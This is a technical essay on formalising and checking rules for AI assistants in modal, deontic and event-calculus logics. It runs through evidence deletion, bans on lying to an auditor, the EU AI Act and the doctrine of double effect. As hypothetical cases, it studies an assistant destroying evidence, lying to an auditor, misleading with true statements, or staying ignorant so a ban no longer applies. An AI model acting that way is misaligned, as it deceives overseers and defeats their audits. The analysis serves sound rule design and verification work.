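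The formula for recklessness has a technical fault. Suppose the assistant empties a temporary folder that contains the ledger, and let *q* be the statement that the folder is empty. The awareness of risk is supposed to come from this part:

B ◇(Stit(*a*, *q*) → *g*)

Here ◇ means "in at least one future that is still open". If the assistant believes it could leave the folder alone, it believes there is an open future in which Stit(*a*, *q*) is false, and an arrow formula is true whenever its first half is false. The condition then holds even for an assistant that has never considered that the ledger might be in the folder. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes this. The formula B ◇(Stit(*a*, *q*) ∧ *g*) means that the assistant believes it could empty the folder and lose the ledger.

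Formal accounts of intention can disagree about coerced actions. Ramírez Abarca compares three drivers who fail to stop for schoolchildren at a crossing. The first drives on knowingly and intentionally. The second drives on because a terrorist in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family. The third presses the brake, but someone has secretly swapped the pedals. The third driver is the least to blame because they don't know that the car will go on. According to Ramírez Abarca, the threatened driver drives on knowingly but without intending to. Under the causal definition by Ward and colleagues, that driver does intend to drive on, because keeping the car moving is a means of saving the family, and means are intended. The doctrine of double effect, which the next section formalises, also depends on this question about means. A company that adopts a purpose ban should decide in advance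 which account to use, because the two can disagree about an assistant that acts under pressure from a user.

A definition of negligence needs a standard for what a reasonable agent would believe. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim use an operator for what an agent is "rationally constrained to believe", meaning what it would be irrational to deny. Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. He can't rationally deny that shops would lock up their watches if everyone with those reasons stole one, so his reasons would no longer apply if everyone acted on them. Replacing B with this operator would forbid the assistant to delete a file when everything it has read shows that the file is evidence, whatever it concluded. This change alone wouldn't cover an assistant that had avoided reading anything. Hooker and Kim also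 assign the obligations to the human programmer, so their "reasonable agent" is a reasonable programmer.

The difference between knowledge and recklessness may be one of degree. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports a proposal by Abbott and Sarch that an artificial agent knows a fact if it knows the fact to be practically certain, but warns that statistical systems are very unlikely to handle facts in this way. The specifier of such a system would have to choose two probability thresholds, one above which the system counts as knowing and a lower one above which the risk counts as substantial.

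### When no deletion is known to be safe

An assistant that knows that exactly one of f1 and f2 is evidence, but not which, faces a problem about safe deletions too. With Safe(*x*) for "deleting *x* destroys no evidence", the order of quantifier and operator matters as it did for belief:

- K ∃*x* Safe(*x*) is true, because in every world that the assistant's knowledge leaves open, one of the files is safe to delete.
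- ∃*x* K Safe(*x*) is false, because neither file is safe in all of those worlds.

*Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion* (Liang and Wáng, 2025) associates the first form with "knowing that" and the second with "knowing how". The assistant knows that a safe deletion exists, but not how to make one.

A well-known puzzle about obligation has the same structure. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B of a flooding mine, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. For the office, a company might give the outcomes these values, where leaving both files alone costs a little disk space:

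| Action | If f1 is evidence | If f2 is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete f1 | 0 | 10 |
| Delete f2 | 10 | 0 |
| Delete neither | 9 | 9 |

Suppose an agent ought to do whatever is best given the facts, including facts it doesn't know. Whichever of the two files is evidence, the best action is to delete the other one. The assistant can therefore conclude that it ought to delete a file, but if it acts on that conclusion without knowing which file is evidence, it may delete the evidence.

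Ramírez Abarca calls this an objective ought and adds a subjective one. One action is subjectively better than another if it does at least as well in every situation the agent can't rule out, and better in at least one. None of the three actions in the table is better than another in this sense, so the assistant has no subjective duty to delete a file. It has no subjective duty to leave the files alone either, because deleting f1 could turn out best.

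Probabilities can also determine what is prohibited. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a further kind of ought by what an agent's beliefs imply about the expected value of its actions. If each file is equally likely to be the evidence, deleting either has an expected value of 5 and deleting neither has 9, so the assistant ought to delete neither. In Ramírez Abarca's version of the mine example, the rescuers believe with probability 0.91 that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking that shaft has an expected value of 9.1, just above the 9 for blocking neither, so they ought to block it. Likewise, an assistant that is 91% sure that f2 is the evidence ought to delete f1. A company that finds this too risky would have to change the values. If destroying evidence counts as −100 instead of 0, the assistant has to be about 99.1%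 sure before it ought to delete f1.

What would make a prohibition fair to an agent in this position? A reasonable minimum is that the agent can comply knowingly and not just by luck. With V for a violation, as before, the condition is:

◇ K Stit(*a*, ¬V)

"Do not delete evidence" passes this test in the two-file case, since the assistant can leave both files alone and know that it has complied. The prohibition fails the test if the company also orders the assistant to delete one of the two files tonight. Deleting the file that isn't evidence would satisfy both orders, but the assistant doesn't know which file that is. The gambler in a puzzle by the philosopher John Horty is in the same position, because he wins only if he correctly guesses how a hidden coin lies. He knows that he ought to win, but he cannot knowingly do so.

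Horty's own solution labels actions by type and ranks the types. "Bet heads", for example, is the same type of action whether the coin shows heads or tails. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca avoid these labels in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* by ranking the actions that an agent can knowingly perform. In the resulting logic, an agent with a subjective duty always knows it has that duty and can always knowingly fulfil it.

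The cautious rule makes the conflict between the two orders explicit. It forbids deleting f1 and forbids deleting f2, so it is obligatory to delete neither, and by axiom D there can't also be a duty to delete one of them. The company therefore has to drop or limit one of the orders. It could limit the duty to free space to cases where there is a file that the assistant believes is safe to delete, ∃*x* B Safe(*x*), and tell the assistant to ask someone when there is no such file.

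Using B rather than K here favours the assistant, because a KD45 believer can always tell by introspection whether it believes a file to be safe. If the rule required knowledge, an assistant with a well-founded but false belief would break it without being able to notice. With B, however, such an assistant could destroy real evidence without breaking any rule. If the company can't accept that risk, it needs a safeguard outside the rule, such as a backup.

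### Lying about one thing

A ban on lying combines an act, a belief and an intention about someone else's belief. Let *a* be the assistant, *u* the auditor and *p* the statement that nobody has deleted anything from the shared folder this week. Cₐᵤ *p* means *a* communicates *p* to *u*.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares formal definitions with five conditions from philosophy. There must be a statement, an addressee, a belief that the statement is false, and an intention to deceive. The fifth condition is that the definition must not require the deception to succeed. Of the definitions of lying in the review, only one, by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, meets all five:

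Cₐᵤ *p* ∧ Bₐ ¬*p* ∧ Iₐ Bᵤ *p*

The assistant tells the auditor that *p*, believes that *p* is false, and intends the auditor to believe *p*. Putting F in front of the whole formula gives a ban on lying to the auditor about *p*. (A ban on all lies at once would need a variable for statements, which this language doesn't have.)

The formula doesn't require *p* to be false. If the assistant tried to delete a file and wrongly thinks it succeeded, it lies when it tells the auditor that *p*, even though *p* is true. An assistant that sincerely repeats a false log entry doesn't lie. Martin Caminada's shorter definition, Cₐ *p* ∧ Bₐ ¬*p*, omits the addressee and the intention, so it counts an assistant as lying when it fills in a sample report to test the printer. Barry O'Neill's definition includes the addressee, but it implies a different intention, Iₐ Bᵤ Bₐ *p*, that the auditor believe the assistant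 believes *p*. An assistant can have this intention without intending the auditor to believe *p*. For example, it might want the auditor to think the assistant's records are out of date, and not care what the auditor believes about the folder.

Rao and Georgeff's intention operator suits this rule better than Cohen and Levesque's, which only lets an agent intend what it believes is not yet the case. Under that restriction, if the assistant knows that the auditor already believes a falsehood *p*, it can't intend the auditor to believe *p*, so confirming *p* doesn't count as lying. Rao and Georgeff's operator has no such restriction.

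An assistant can also escape the ban by never looking at the deletion log. It then has no belief about *p* either way, and Bₐ ¬*p* is false. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call such talk bullshit, and Sakama and colleagues have a separate formula for the variety intended to be believed. A company can cover both by replacing Bₐ ¬*p* with ¬Bₐ *p*:

F(Cₐᵤ *p* ∧ ¬Bₐ *p* ∧ Iₐ Bᵤ *p*)

If an assistant's beliefs are consistent and it believes ¬*p*, it doesn't believe *p*, so this version still forbids lying. As with the cautious rule about deletion, ignorance no longer exempts the assistant. Neither version stops it from misleading the auditor with true statements, for instance by listing the harmless files it deleted today when it wiped the ledger last week. Heidenreich classes that as deception, which doesn't require a false statement but does require that the victim ends up misled.

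### Manipulative systems under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. The first prohibition covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion works by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, "thereby causing" them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

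"Objective" and "effect" are alternatives with very different mental conditions. The objective is a matter of purpose. The effect requires no state of mind, as in strict liability, although the word "purposefully" brings one back for manipulative techniques. A first translation for use is:

∀*x* ((Technique(*x*) ∧ (I Distort(*x*) ∨ Distort(*x*)) ∧ Harm(*x*)) → F Use(*x*))

Here Harm(*x*) covers actual and reasonably likely harm. The specifier has to add a subscript to I because the provision leaves open whether the objective belongs to the system, its developer or the business that uses it.

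The words "thereby causing" pose a problem of scope. Let Decide(*x*) mean that people actually make a different decision because of the distortion. If this is a separate requirement, the condition contains (I Distort(*x*) ∨ Distort(*x*)) ∧ Decide(*x*). But Decide(*x*) already implies Distort(*x*), so the objective makes no difference to what is prohibited. The alternative is to put the decision inside both branches:

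I(Distort(*x*) ∧ Decide(*x*)) ∨ (Distort(*x*) ∧ Decide(*x*))

Under this version, a system built to change people's decisions meets this part of the condition even if it doesn't change any. One reason to prefer this version is that neither of the two words in the Act is redundant, though only a court can settle what the provision means.

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, a study written with Christoph Benzmüller, translated parts of the Act with LogiKEy, a framework that represents many different logics inside higher-order logic so that the same software can reason with all of them. For Article 5, the study used Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation. In the notation used here, its formula for the first item is:

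∀*x* ((Subliminal(*x*) ∧ HasConsequence(*x*, harm) ∧ HasPurpose(*x*, distort)) → O Prohibited(*x*))

This formula covers the objective but not the effect, and subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones. Suppose a shopping app flashes images too briefly for anyone to notice. Its developers only wanted a livelier loading screen, but the images push customers into loans they can't repay. The Act covers the app because of its effect, but the formula doesn't because the app lacks the purpose. Adding "or HasConsequence(*x*, distort)" beside the purpose would cover such cases.

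HasPurpose is also an ordinary predicate, so nothing in the formula connects a purpose with what anyone believes or chooses. Prohibited is a predicate too, so O Prohibited(*x*) means that *x* ought to be prohibited, and the specifier needs a further axiom to derive F Use(*x*) from it.

Within these limits, an automatic prover confirmed that a sample system fell under the rules, and a model finder produced a counterexample when part of the information about the system was left out. The study also formalised obligations, permissions and some contrary-to-duty rules. It had less success with agency. The model finder found no model for a full stit logic with time and obligation, probably because all of that logic's models are infinite. For two simpler extensions with duties for particular kinds of agent, it found models with up to two worlds for one and only a single world for the other, more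 flexible one.

Lawniczak identifies beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms as further features of the Act, but the experiments don't cover them, and they cover only some combinations of the features they do include. The omission of belief changes who has a duty. Article 20 requires corrective action from providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules. These are two grades of guilt side by side, actual belief and what a reasonable provider *r* would believe. For a provider *v*, they become:

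(Bᵥ ¬Conforms(*x*) ∨ Bᵣ ¬Conforms(*x*)) → Oᵥ Correct(*x*)

In the study's encoding of a duty under this article, the duty instead arises when the system doesn't comply. A provider that wrongly believes its system is faulty therefore has a duty under the Act but not under the encoding. If the system has a hidden fault that nobody had reason to suspect, the provider has a duty under the encoding but not under the Act.

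## A worked specification: the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle that sometimes permits an agent to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even where it would not permit the same harm as a means to that result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). An office assistant might appeal to the doctrine if it deletes a log to free a full disk, knowing that this also hides an error, but it could not if it hides the error to get a clean audit report.

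Govindarajulu and Bringsjord translated the doctrine into DCEC in 2017 and tested the result on two well-known moral dilemmas. The specification combines intention, obligation, utility and causation, so it is a good case for checking whether formulas mean what their authors intended.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

DCEC extends the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events change the world over time. Every term has a sort, or type:

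- An Agent is a human or a machine.
- An ActionType is a kind of action, such as eating. If agent *a* does something of type α, the result is an Action, written action(*a*, α), and every Action is an Event.
- A Moment is a point in time.
- A Fluent is a state that may hold at some moments and not at others, such as dead(*p*).

The formula happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* occurs at moment *t*, and Holds(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* holds at *t*. A fluent stays as it is unless an event initiates or terminates it.

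Belief is not a fluent in DCEC. The RAIR Lab, the group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that develops the calculus, gives the reason familiar from Moe and the knife: one could then substitute names inside beliefs. Belief is instead an operator with an agent and a moment, so B(*a*, *t*, φ) means that *a* believes φ at *t*. Knowledge, desire, intention and perception work the same way. The obligation operator also has a place for a condition. For file 17, the clause about belief becomes:

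O(*a*, *t*, B(*a*, *t*, Evidence(f17)), ¬happens(action(*a*\*, delete(f17)), *t*′))

This means that if *a* believes at *t* that file 17 is evidence, it is obliged not to delete the file at *t*′.

DCEC has no possible worlds. Its operators get their meaning from rules of proof, including these:

- If an agent believes some formulas at one moment, it believes whatever follows from them at that moment and every later one.
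- An agent knows what it perceives, and what it knows is true.
- If an agent believes φ, and correctly believes that it has an obligation to do χ if φ, then it knows that it intends χ.
- If an agent intends something, it later perceives that thing happening.

A specifier who can't draw a model has to work out what the rules exclude. Under the first rule, an assistant can never forget a belief. So if it first believes that file 17 is evidence and later believes that it isn't, it holds both beliefs and therefore believes every statement.

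The last rule assumes that agents always carry out their intentions, a limitation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*. There the rule applies to any intended statement, including one that an action will not happen. If an assistant correctly believes in advance that it must not delete a file, the rules imply that it intends not to delete it, perceives that it doesn't, and therefore doesn't. Adding the fact that the assistant did delete the file makes the description contradictory. A company that wants to describe deliberate violations has to weaken this rule.

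### The doctrine in words and in formulas

The formal conditions use a set Γ of background formulas, which contains the available information about the world and the agent. Γ ⊢ φ means that one can prove φ from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that one can't. A utility function μ assigns a number to each fluent at each moment. Good effects have positive utility and bad effects negative utility. An action of type α by agent *a* at moment *t*, in situation σ, complies with the doctrine up to a time horizon *H* if it meets these conditions:

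- F1: the action is not forbidden. The formula is Γ ⊬ ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)).
- F2: its net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ. For each moment after *t* up to *H*, one adds the utilities of the fluents that the action initiates and subtracts those of the fluents it terminates. Γ must imply that the total over all these moments exceeds γ.
- F3a: the agent intends a good effect. Γ must imply that it intends some good fluent the action initiates to hold, or some bad fluent the action terminates not to hold.
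- F3b: the agent intends no bad effect. For every bad fluent *f* that the action initiates, and every moment *y* after *t* up to *H*, Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *y*)). A similar condition covers good fluents that the action terminates.
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one. If a bad fluent *f* holds at *t*₁ and a good fluent *g* holds at *t*₂, then Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*f*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)), where ▷ stands for "is a means to". Three parallel conditions cover effects that consist in a fluent's not holding.

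To test whether *f* is a means to *g*, one removes from Γ every formula containing a name that occurs in *f*, then checks whether *g* still comes about. If it doesn't, *f* was a means. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, someone throws a stone at a window. Without the stone the window would not break, so the throw is a means to breaking it.

The fifth clause of the informal doctrine is that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act. The formal version omits this clause because it is counterfactual, and counterfactual reasoning is hard to compute. The paper on counterfactuals splits the clause into a desire that the situation be different and a belief that the agent would not then perform the action.

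That paper also adds a conditional, φ ↪ ψ, for "if φ were true, ψ would be". Γ proves it if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ (or if φ itself is inconsistent). This looks too permissive. Suppose Γ contains the fact that the agent throws a switch and a rule that it throws the switch only in an emergency. Γ then proves both that the agent would throw the switch if there were no emergency, using only the fact, and that it wouldn't, using only the rule.

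### Two trolleys

In both simulations, a runaway trolley is heading towards two people, P1 and P2, who can't get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop the trolley but kill P3.

A death has a utility of −1, every other fluent has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Γ also contains an obligation to save P1 and P2, from which the rules of DCEC derive the agent's intention to save them. Simulating the events took about a second or less:

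| Scenario | Formulae in Γ | Time without the action | Time with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s |
| Pushing | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s |

A theorem prover then took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. The scenarios differ only on F4. Switching the trolley would still save the other two if P3 were absent, so P3's death is a side effect and switching passes. Pushing fails because, without P3, there is nobody to push and the trolley keeps going. The prover took 0.49 seconds to check F4 for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing.

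Because the test removes P3 altogether, rather than just P3's death, it avoids the argument that the agent needed P3's body to stop the trolley but not the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the difficulty of separating such harms from the means, known as the "problem of closeness", among the criticisms of the doctrine.

The result depends on F4. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. Dropping F4 from the formal conditions gives something close to that doctrine, and the push would then be permitted.

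### Auditing the permission and the utility

The formula for F1 contains one negation too many. An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, so ¬O(…, ¬happens(…)) means that the action is not forbidden. F1 as printed in the preprint therefore requires that one *can't* prove the action is not forbidden. The two possible repairs differ when Γ doesn't settle whether the action is forbidden. The table assumes that Γ is consistent.

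| What Γ implies about the action | F1 as printed | Repair 1: Γ ⊬ O(…, ¬happens(…)) | Repair 2: Γ ⊢ ¬O(…, ¬happens(…)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | passes | fails | fails |
| It is not forbidden | fails | passes | passes |
| Neither | passes | passes | fails |

The conference version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also uses the wording "not forbidden". Both versions list the formula ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬φ) among what one must be able to assert about a system before checking it, which fits the second repair best. The formula appears under "Prohibitions", though it expresses the absence of one. A successful simulation needn't reveal the error. If the trolley axioms leave open whether switching is forbidden, switching satisfies both the printed formula and the first repair.

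F2 has a different problem. The utility function in the simulations gives no fluent positive utility, so an action can score above 0 only by terminating a death. But P1 and P2 are still alive when the agent acts. Suppose it switches the trolley at moment 3 and the horizon is moment 10. P3's death counts as −1 at each of the seven moments from 4 to 10, for a total of −7. If only the immediate effects of switching count, such as the trolley's new track, the total is 0, so neither way of counting gives a total above 0.5.

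One remedy is to count a death the action prevents as one it terminates. Each moment then contributes −1 for P3 and +2 for the others. This is probably closest to the intended reading, because the paper reports that F3a holds, and with no positive utilities F3a also requires the action to terminate something bad.

Another remedy is to add up the utilities of the states that hold in each simulation and subtract the total for doing nothing. In the simulations, the trolley advances one position per moment. Assuming people die when the trolley reaches them, P1 dies at moment 4 and P2 at moment 5 if the agent does nothing, and P3 dies at moment 6 if the agent switches the trolley. The table compares the methods and adds a case where only P1 is on the main track.

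| Method for F2 | Two people on the main track | Only P1 on the main track |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | −7 | −7 |
| Prevented deaths count as terminated | 7 | 0 |
| Total utility minus the total for doing nothing | 8 | 2 |

The last method lets the agent kill one person to save one other, because P3 dies two moments later than P1 would have. Comparing only the number of deaths at the horizon would avoid this. This comparison gives a net benefit of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two.

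Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger, and that the horizon could even be infinite. This is right for F3b and F4, which are then checked at more moments. But a longer horizon makes F2 easier to satisfy if a benefit lasts, because the total keeps growing, and with an infinite horizon any constant benefit is enough. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a benefit of 0.1 per moment is too small over four moments, where it totals 0.4, but large enough over six, where it totals 0.6.

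Some of the formulas also break DCEC's grammar. An obligation has to concern the agent's own action, but the trolley obligation is that P1 and P2 never be dead. F1 has *a* where the grammar requires *a*\*, the agent as it thinks of itself. The trolley formulas contain Holds(dead(P1, *t*)) instead of Holds(dead(P1), *t*), which gives "dead" one argument too many. These slips are easy to correct, and a program that checks sorts would find them before anyone ran a simulation.

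### Auditing the intentions

F3b requires only that a bad intention be unprovable from Γ, so an agent passes if its bad intention is missing from Γ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. They say that only the other system complies. Under F3b, however, the system that likes killing dogs also passes if nobody has recorded its intention in Γ.

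F3a requires proof of a good intention, but it offers little protection. In the trolley simulations, that proof comes from the agent's duty to save P1 and P2 and its belief that it has this duty. An agent that also wanted P3 dead would have the same duty and belief, so it would pass both conditions unless Γ included that desire.

The stricter alternative is Γ ⊢ ¬I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *y*)), which requires proof that the agent does *not* intend the bad effect. An incomplete record then counts against the agent. This is safer, but it requires evidence about every bad effect, and getting that evidence about a real system is a separate problem.

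F3a also differs from the informal clause, which says that the agent intends *only* the good effects, whereas the formula requires at least one. A comment beside the formula adds that F2 should still hold after removing all the other good effects, but the formula doesn't include this condition. This matters if the agent switches the trolley to save P1 and doesn't care about P2. If we leave out P2's survival and count prevented deaths as terminated, the net utility is 0, so the agent fails the test in the comment but satisfies the formula.

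### Auditing "means"

The printed definition of "means" removes the wrong formulas. It uses an operation ⊗(Γ, θ), which gives all the formulas in Γ that contain none of the names in θ. This set already describes the world without the things named in θ, but the definition subtracts it from Γ, leaving only the formulas that contain at least one of those names. The conference version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appears to have the same subtraction.

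For the push, the printed test would keep only the formulas about P3, discarding those that put the trolley on the track. The remaining formulas would not imply that P1 dies, so P3's death would not count as a means and the push would pass F4. Since the simulation rejected the push, the program presumably followed the prose description. Deleting "Γ −" corrects the formula by making it test what follows from ⊗(Γ, θ).

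The specification also needs two smaller repairs. The definition has the form "if *f* and *g* both hold, then *g* fails without the things in *f*", which is trivially true when *f* or *g* doesn't hold. A death that never happens would therefore count as a means to a rescue that comes later. Replacing "if … then" with "and" fixes this. F4 also requires a proof that *f* is *not* a means, but the definition covers only proofs that it is one. F4 should instead require that there be no proof that *f* is a means.

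Even the corrected test depends on which names the formulas use. Suppose P3 is the only witness to a crime, and the formula recording the push uses the term "the witness" for him, while the list of effects contains only dead(P3). Removing the formulas that contain "P3" then leaves the push in place. The trolley still stops and the other two still survive, so the test counts P3's death as a side effect.

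Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that the definition relies on the unique names assumption, which allows each thing at most one name. For cases where the assumption fails, they give a version that removes every formula containing a term that Γ proves equal to one of the listed names. If Γ implies that P3 is the witness, this version also removes the push, and F4 gives the right verdict.

The repair doesn't help F3b, which has a name inside an intention. Suppose Γ records that the agent intends the witness to be dead. F3b checks for an intention that P3 be dead, and DCEC doesn't allow substitution inside I, so the agent passes. If the specifier listed the effect under both names, as dead(P3) and dead(witness), F3b would detect the intention. But F2 adds up utilities over the same list, so it would count one death twice. The specification therefore needs one list for F2 that includes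 each effect once, and another for F3b that includes each effect under every name.

Complex names cause trouble even with the repair, because the test also lists the names they contain. Suppose the assistant deletes a log to free disk space, and this hides an error that has two names in Γ, e7 and errorIn(log).

- If the bad effect is hidden(e7), the repaired test removes formulas containing e7 or errorIn(log). The deletion of the log stays in Γ and the disk still becomes free, so hiding the error is a side effect.
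- If the bad effect is hidden(errorIn(log)), the test also removes every formula containing "log", including the one about the deletion. The disk stays full, so hiding the error is a means.

These are the same error and the same deletion. Requiring unique names would force the specifier to choose one of the two names, and that choice would decide whether the assistant complied. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede a related weakness, that the test becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object, as when someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. They call the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt. For an office, removing the bad effect itself and keeping the objects would be safer, but the problem of closeness would then return.

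### Self-sacrifice

The original conditions also forbid some heroic acts. Suppose the agent can stop the trolley only by jumping in front of it. Removing every formula that mentions the agent removes the jump, so the agent's own death counts as a means and the act fails F4.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a later version that permits such sacrifices. It makes an exception to the ban on harmful means if the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. It also turns the first two conditions into requirements on the agent's beliefs. When the agent acts, it must believe that the action is not forbidden and that the action's net utility exceeds the threshold.

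Moving these conditions changes which agents comply. An agent that switches the trolley because it wrongly believes the second track is empty now meets the condition on utility, even if there are ten people on that track. An agent that has never heard of a ban can also meet the first condition, but only if it believes the action is allowed, rather than having no opinion. In this respect the condition resembles the second repair of F1, with the agent's beliefs in place of Γ.

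The exception for self-sacrifice depends on what the agent knows, and an agent can know only what is true. The exception therefore doesn't apply if the agent jumps in the mistaken belief that nobody else will be hurt. So the later version excuses a mistake about how much good an action does, but not about who it harms. This is defensible because otherwise the rule could allow an agent to use other people as a means just because it was wrong about the danger to them.

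The agent must also know that the harm is confined to *it itself*, not just to assistant 4, so the exception needs *de se* terms. Govindarajulu and colleagues require a logic of ethics to include such terms. But the simplified calculus for which they sketch a proof procedure has neither these terms nor a knowledge operator, so it can't yet express the exception.

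## Checking an agent against the formula

Even when a formula means what the company intended, someone has to check whether the assistant obeys it. A checker can explore every run of the assistant's program, prove that the formula follows from a description of the assistant, or watch the assistant while it works. Each method requires a way to tell what the assistant believes and intends.

### Reading beliefs off a program

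Checking the assistant against the formula is easiest if it is a BDI program, which stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit data. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for such programs. AJPF runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine, whereas many model checkers work on a simplified model of the program. The virtual machine returns to every point where the run could have gone differently and tries the alternatives.

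AJPF's property language defines its operators by the program's data. For a simple statement *f*:

- B *f* is true if *f* follows from the agent's stored beliefs by whatever inference the programming language performs.
- G *f* is true if *f* is among the agent's goals.
- I *f* is true if *f* is among its goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it.
- A *f* is true if *f* was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it.

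A specifier can combine these with "not", "or" and operators for time, such as □ ("at every moment from now on") and ◇ ("now or later").

The definitions can make a test trivial. *Model Checking AORTA* (Jensen, 2015) gives □(I *f* → G *f*), which says that an agent always intends only what it has as a goal, as an example of a property worth checking. Under the definition of I above, no program can fail this test. Whether I *f* is true also depends on what the programmer called the goal. If the goal is tidy(folder) and the plan for it deletes the log, I Hidden(error) is false even if the programmer wrote the plan to hide the error.

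The clause about belief needs some care too. An obvious version for file 17 is:

□(A delete(f17) → ¬B Evidence(f17))

Suppose the assistant deletes file 17, believing it is a price list, and the auditor then emails to ask for it. The assistant now believes that the file is evidence, and until it acts again, the deletion is still its last action. AJPF would therefore report a violation, although the assistant did nothing wrong. AJPF would also pass an assistant that deletes a file it believes is evidence, if it discards that belief in the same step. One remedy is to have the program add the belief Deleting(f17) just before it issues the command and remove it just afterwards. The specifier can then check that the assistant never believes both Deleting(f17) and Evidence(f17).

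Only ground atoms, which are simple statements about named things, may stand inside AJPF's operators. This excludes several formulas from earlier sections:

- B ¬Evidence(f17) has a negation inside B, so the cautious rule needs a separate atom such as Cleared(f17).
- B ∃*x* Evidence(*x*) has a quantifier inside B.
- Iₐ Bᵤ *p*, from the ban on lying, has one operator inside another.
- ∃*x* B Evidence(*x*) quantifies into a belief.

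Dennis and colleagues write "for all" in some properties, but only as shorthand for a list. A property about every square of a three-by-three grid becomes nine statements joined by "and". A rule about 500 files becomes 500 statements, none of which covers a file added later. Each statement also uses a particular name, so if the program has stored Evidence(attachment3), B Evidence(f17) is false unless the program can infer Evidence(f17) from what it has stored.

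The missing negation affects the paper's account of safety. Dennis and colleagues propose to check □B ¬bad, which they paraphrase as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That paraphrase corresponds to □¬B bad, the only one of the two formulas that fits the grammar. The two are not equivalent, because an undecided agent satisfies □¬B bad but not □B ¬bad.

### What one check costs

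In one of their case studies, Dennis and colleagues checked a program that steers a satellite to its place in a formation. Whenever the program took an action, the checker supplied every combination of the perceptions under consideration, instead of using a model of space or the satellite's hardware. The result therefore holds however those perceptions arrive. The simplest property was that if the satellite gets a plan when it requests one, and carrying out the plan leads it to believe it has arrived, it will eventually believe it is holding the middle position.

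| Property | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs always work | one | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The times are for a laptop. When all three thrusters could break, the property about repairs was too large to check in a reasonable time. An assistant that can receive any email has far more possible perceptions than this satellite, so whoever writes the specification would have to group emails into a few kinds, such as "requests file 17" and "other".

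The effort led the programmers to add plans for cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre.

These results are about what the satellite believes. To conclude that it is in position, we must also assume that its sensors are right. Dennis and colleagues prefer to state such assumptions openly rather than leave them implicit in a model of the world. A similar check on the office assistant could show that it never deletes a file it has recorded as evidence, but not that it records the right files.

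### Proving that the rule follows

A theorem prover works from premises that describe the agent. Govindarajulu and colleagues reject two obvious ways of using a first-order prover for DCEC. Treating the operators as predicates is fast but can produce contradictions, while encoding all of DCEC's rules of proof in first-order logic is accurate but slow. Their alternative, called shadowing, has three steps:

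1. Replace each formula that begins with an operator by a single letter, always using the same letter for the same formula, and give the result to a first-order prover.
2. If the prover finds no proof, apply the rules for belief and obligation to the original formulas, and add the results to the premises.
3. Go back to step 1, or give up if step 2 added nothing new.

Suppose the goal is to prove Forbidden(f17), meaning that deleting file 17 is forbidden, from four premises. The moment *t*₂ is later than *t*₁.

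| Premise | What the first-order prover receives |
|---|---|
| B(*a*, *t*₁, Ledger(f17)) | *P* |
| B(*a*, *t*₁, ∀*x* (Ledger(*x*) → Evidence(*x*))) | *Q* |
| B(*a*, *t*₂, Evidence(f17)) → Forbidden(f17) | *R* → Forbidden(f17) |
| f17 = attachment3 | f17 = attachment3 |

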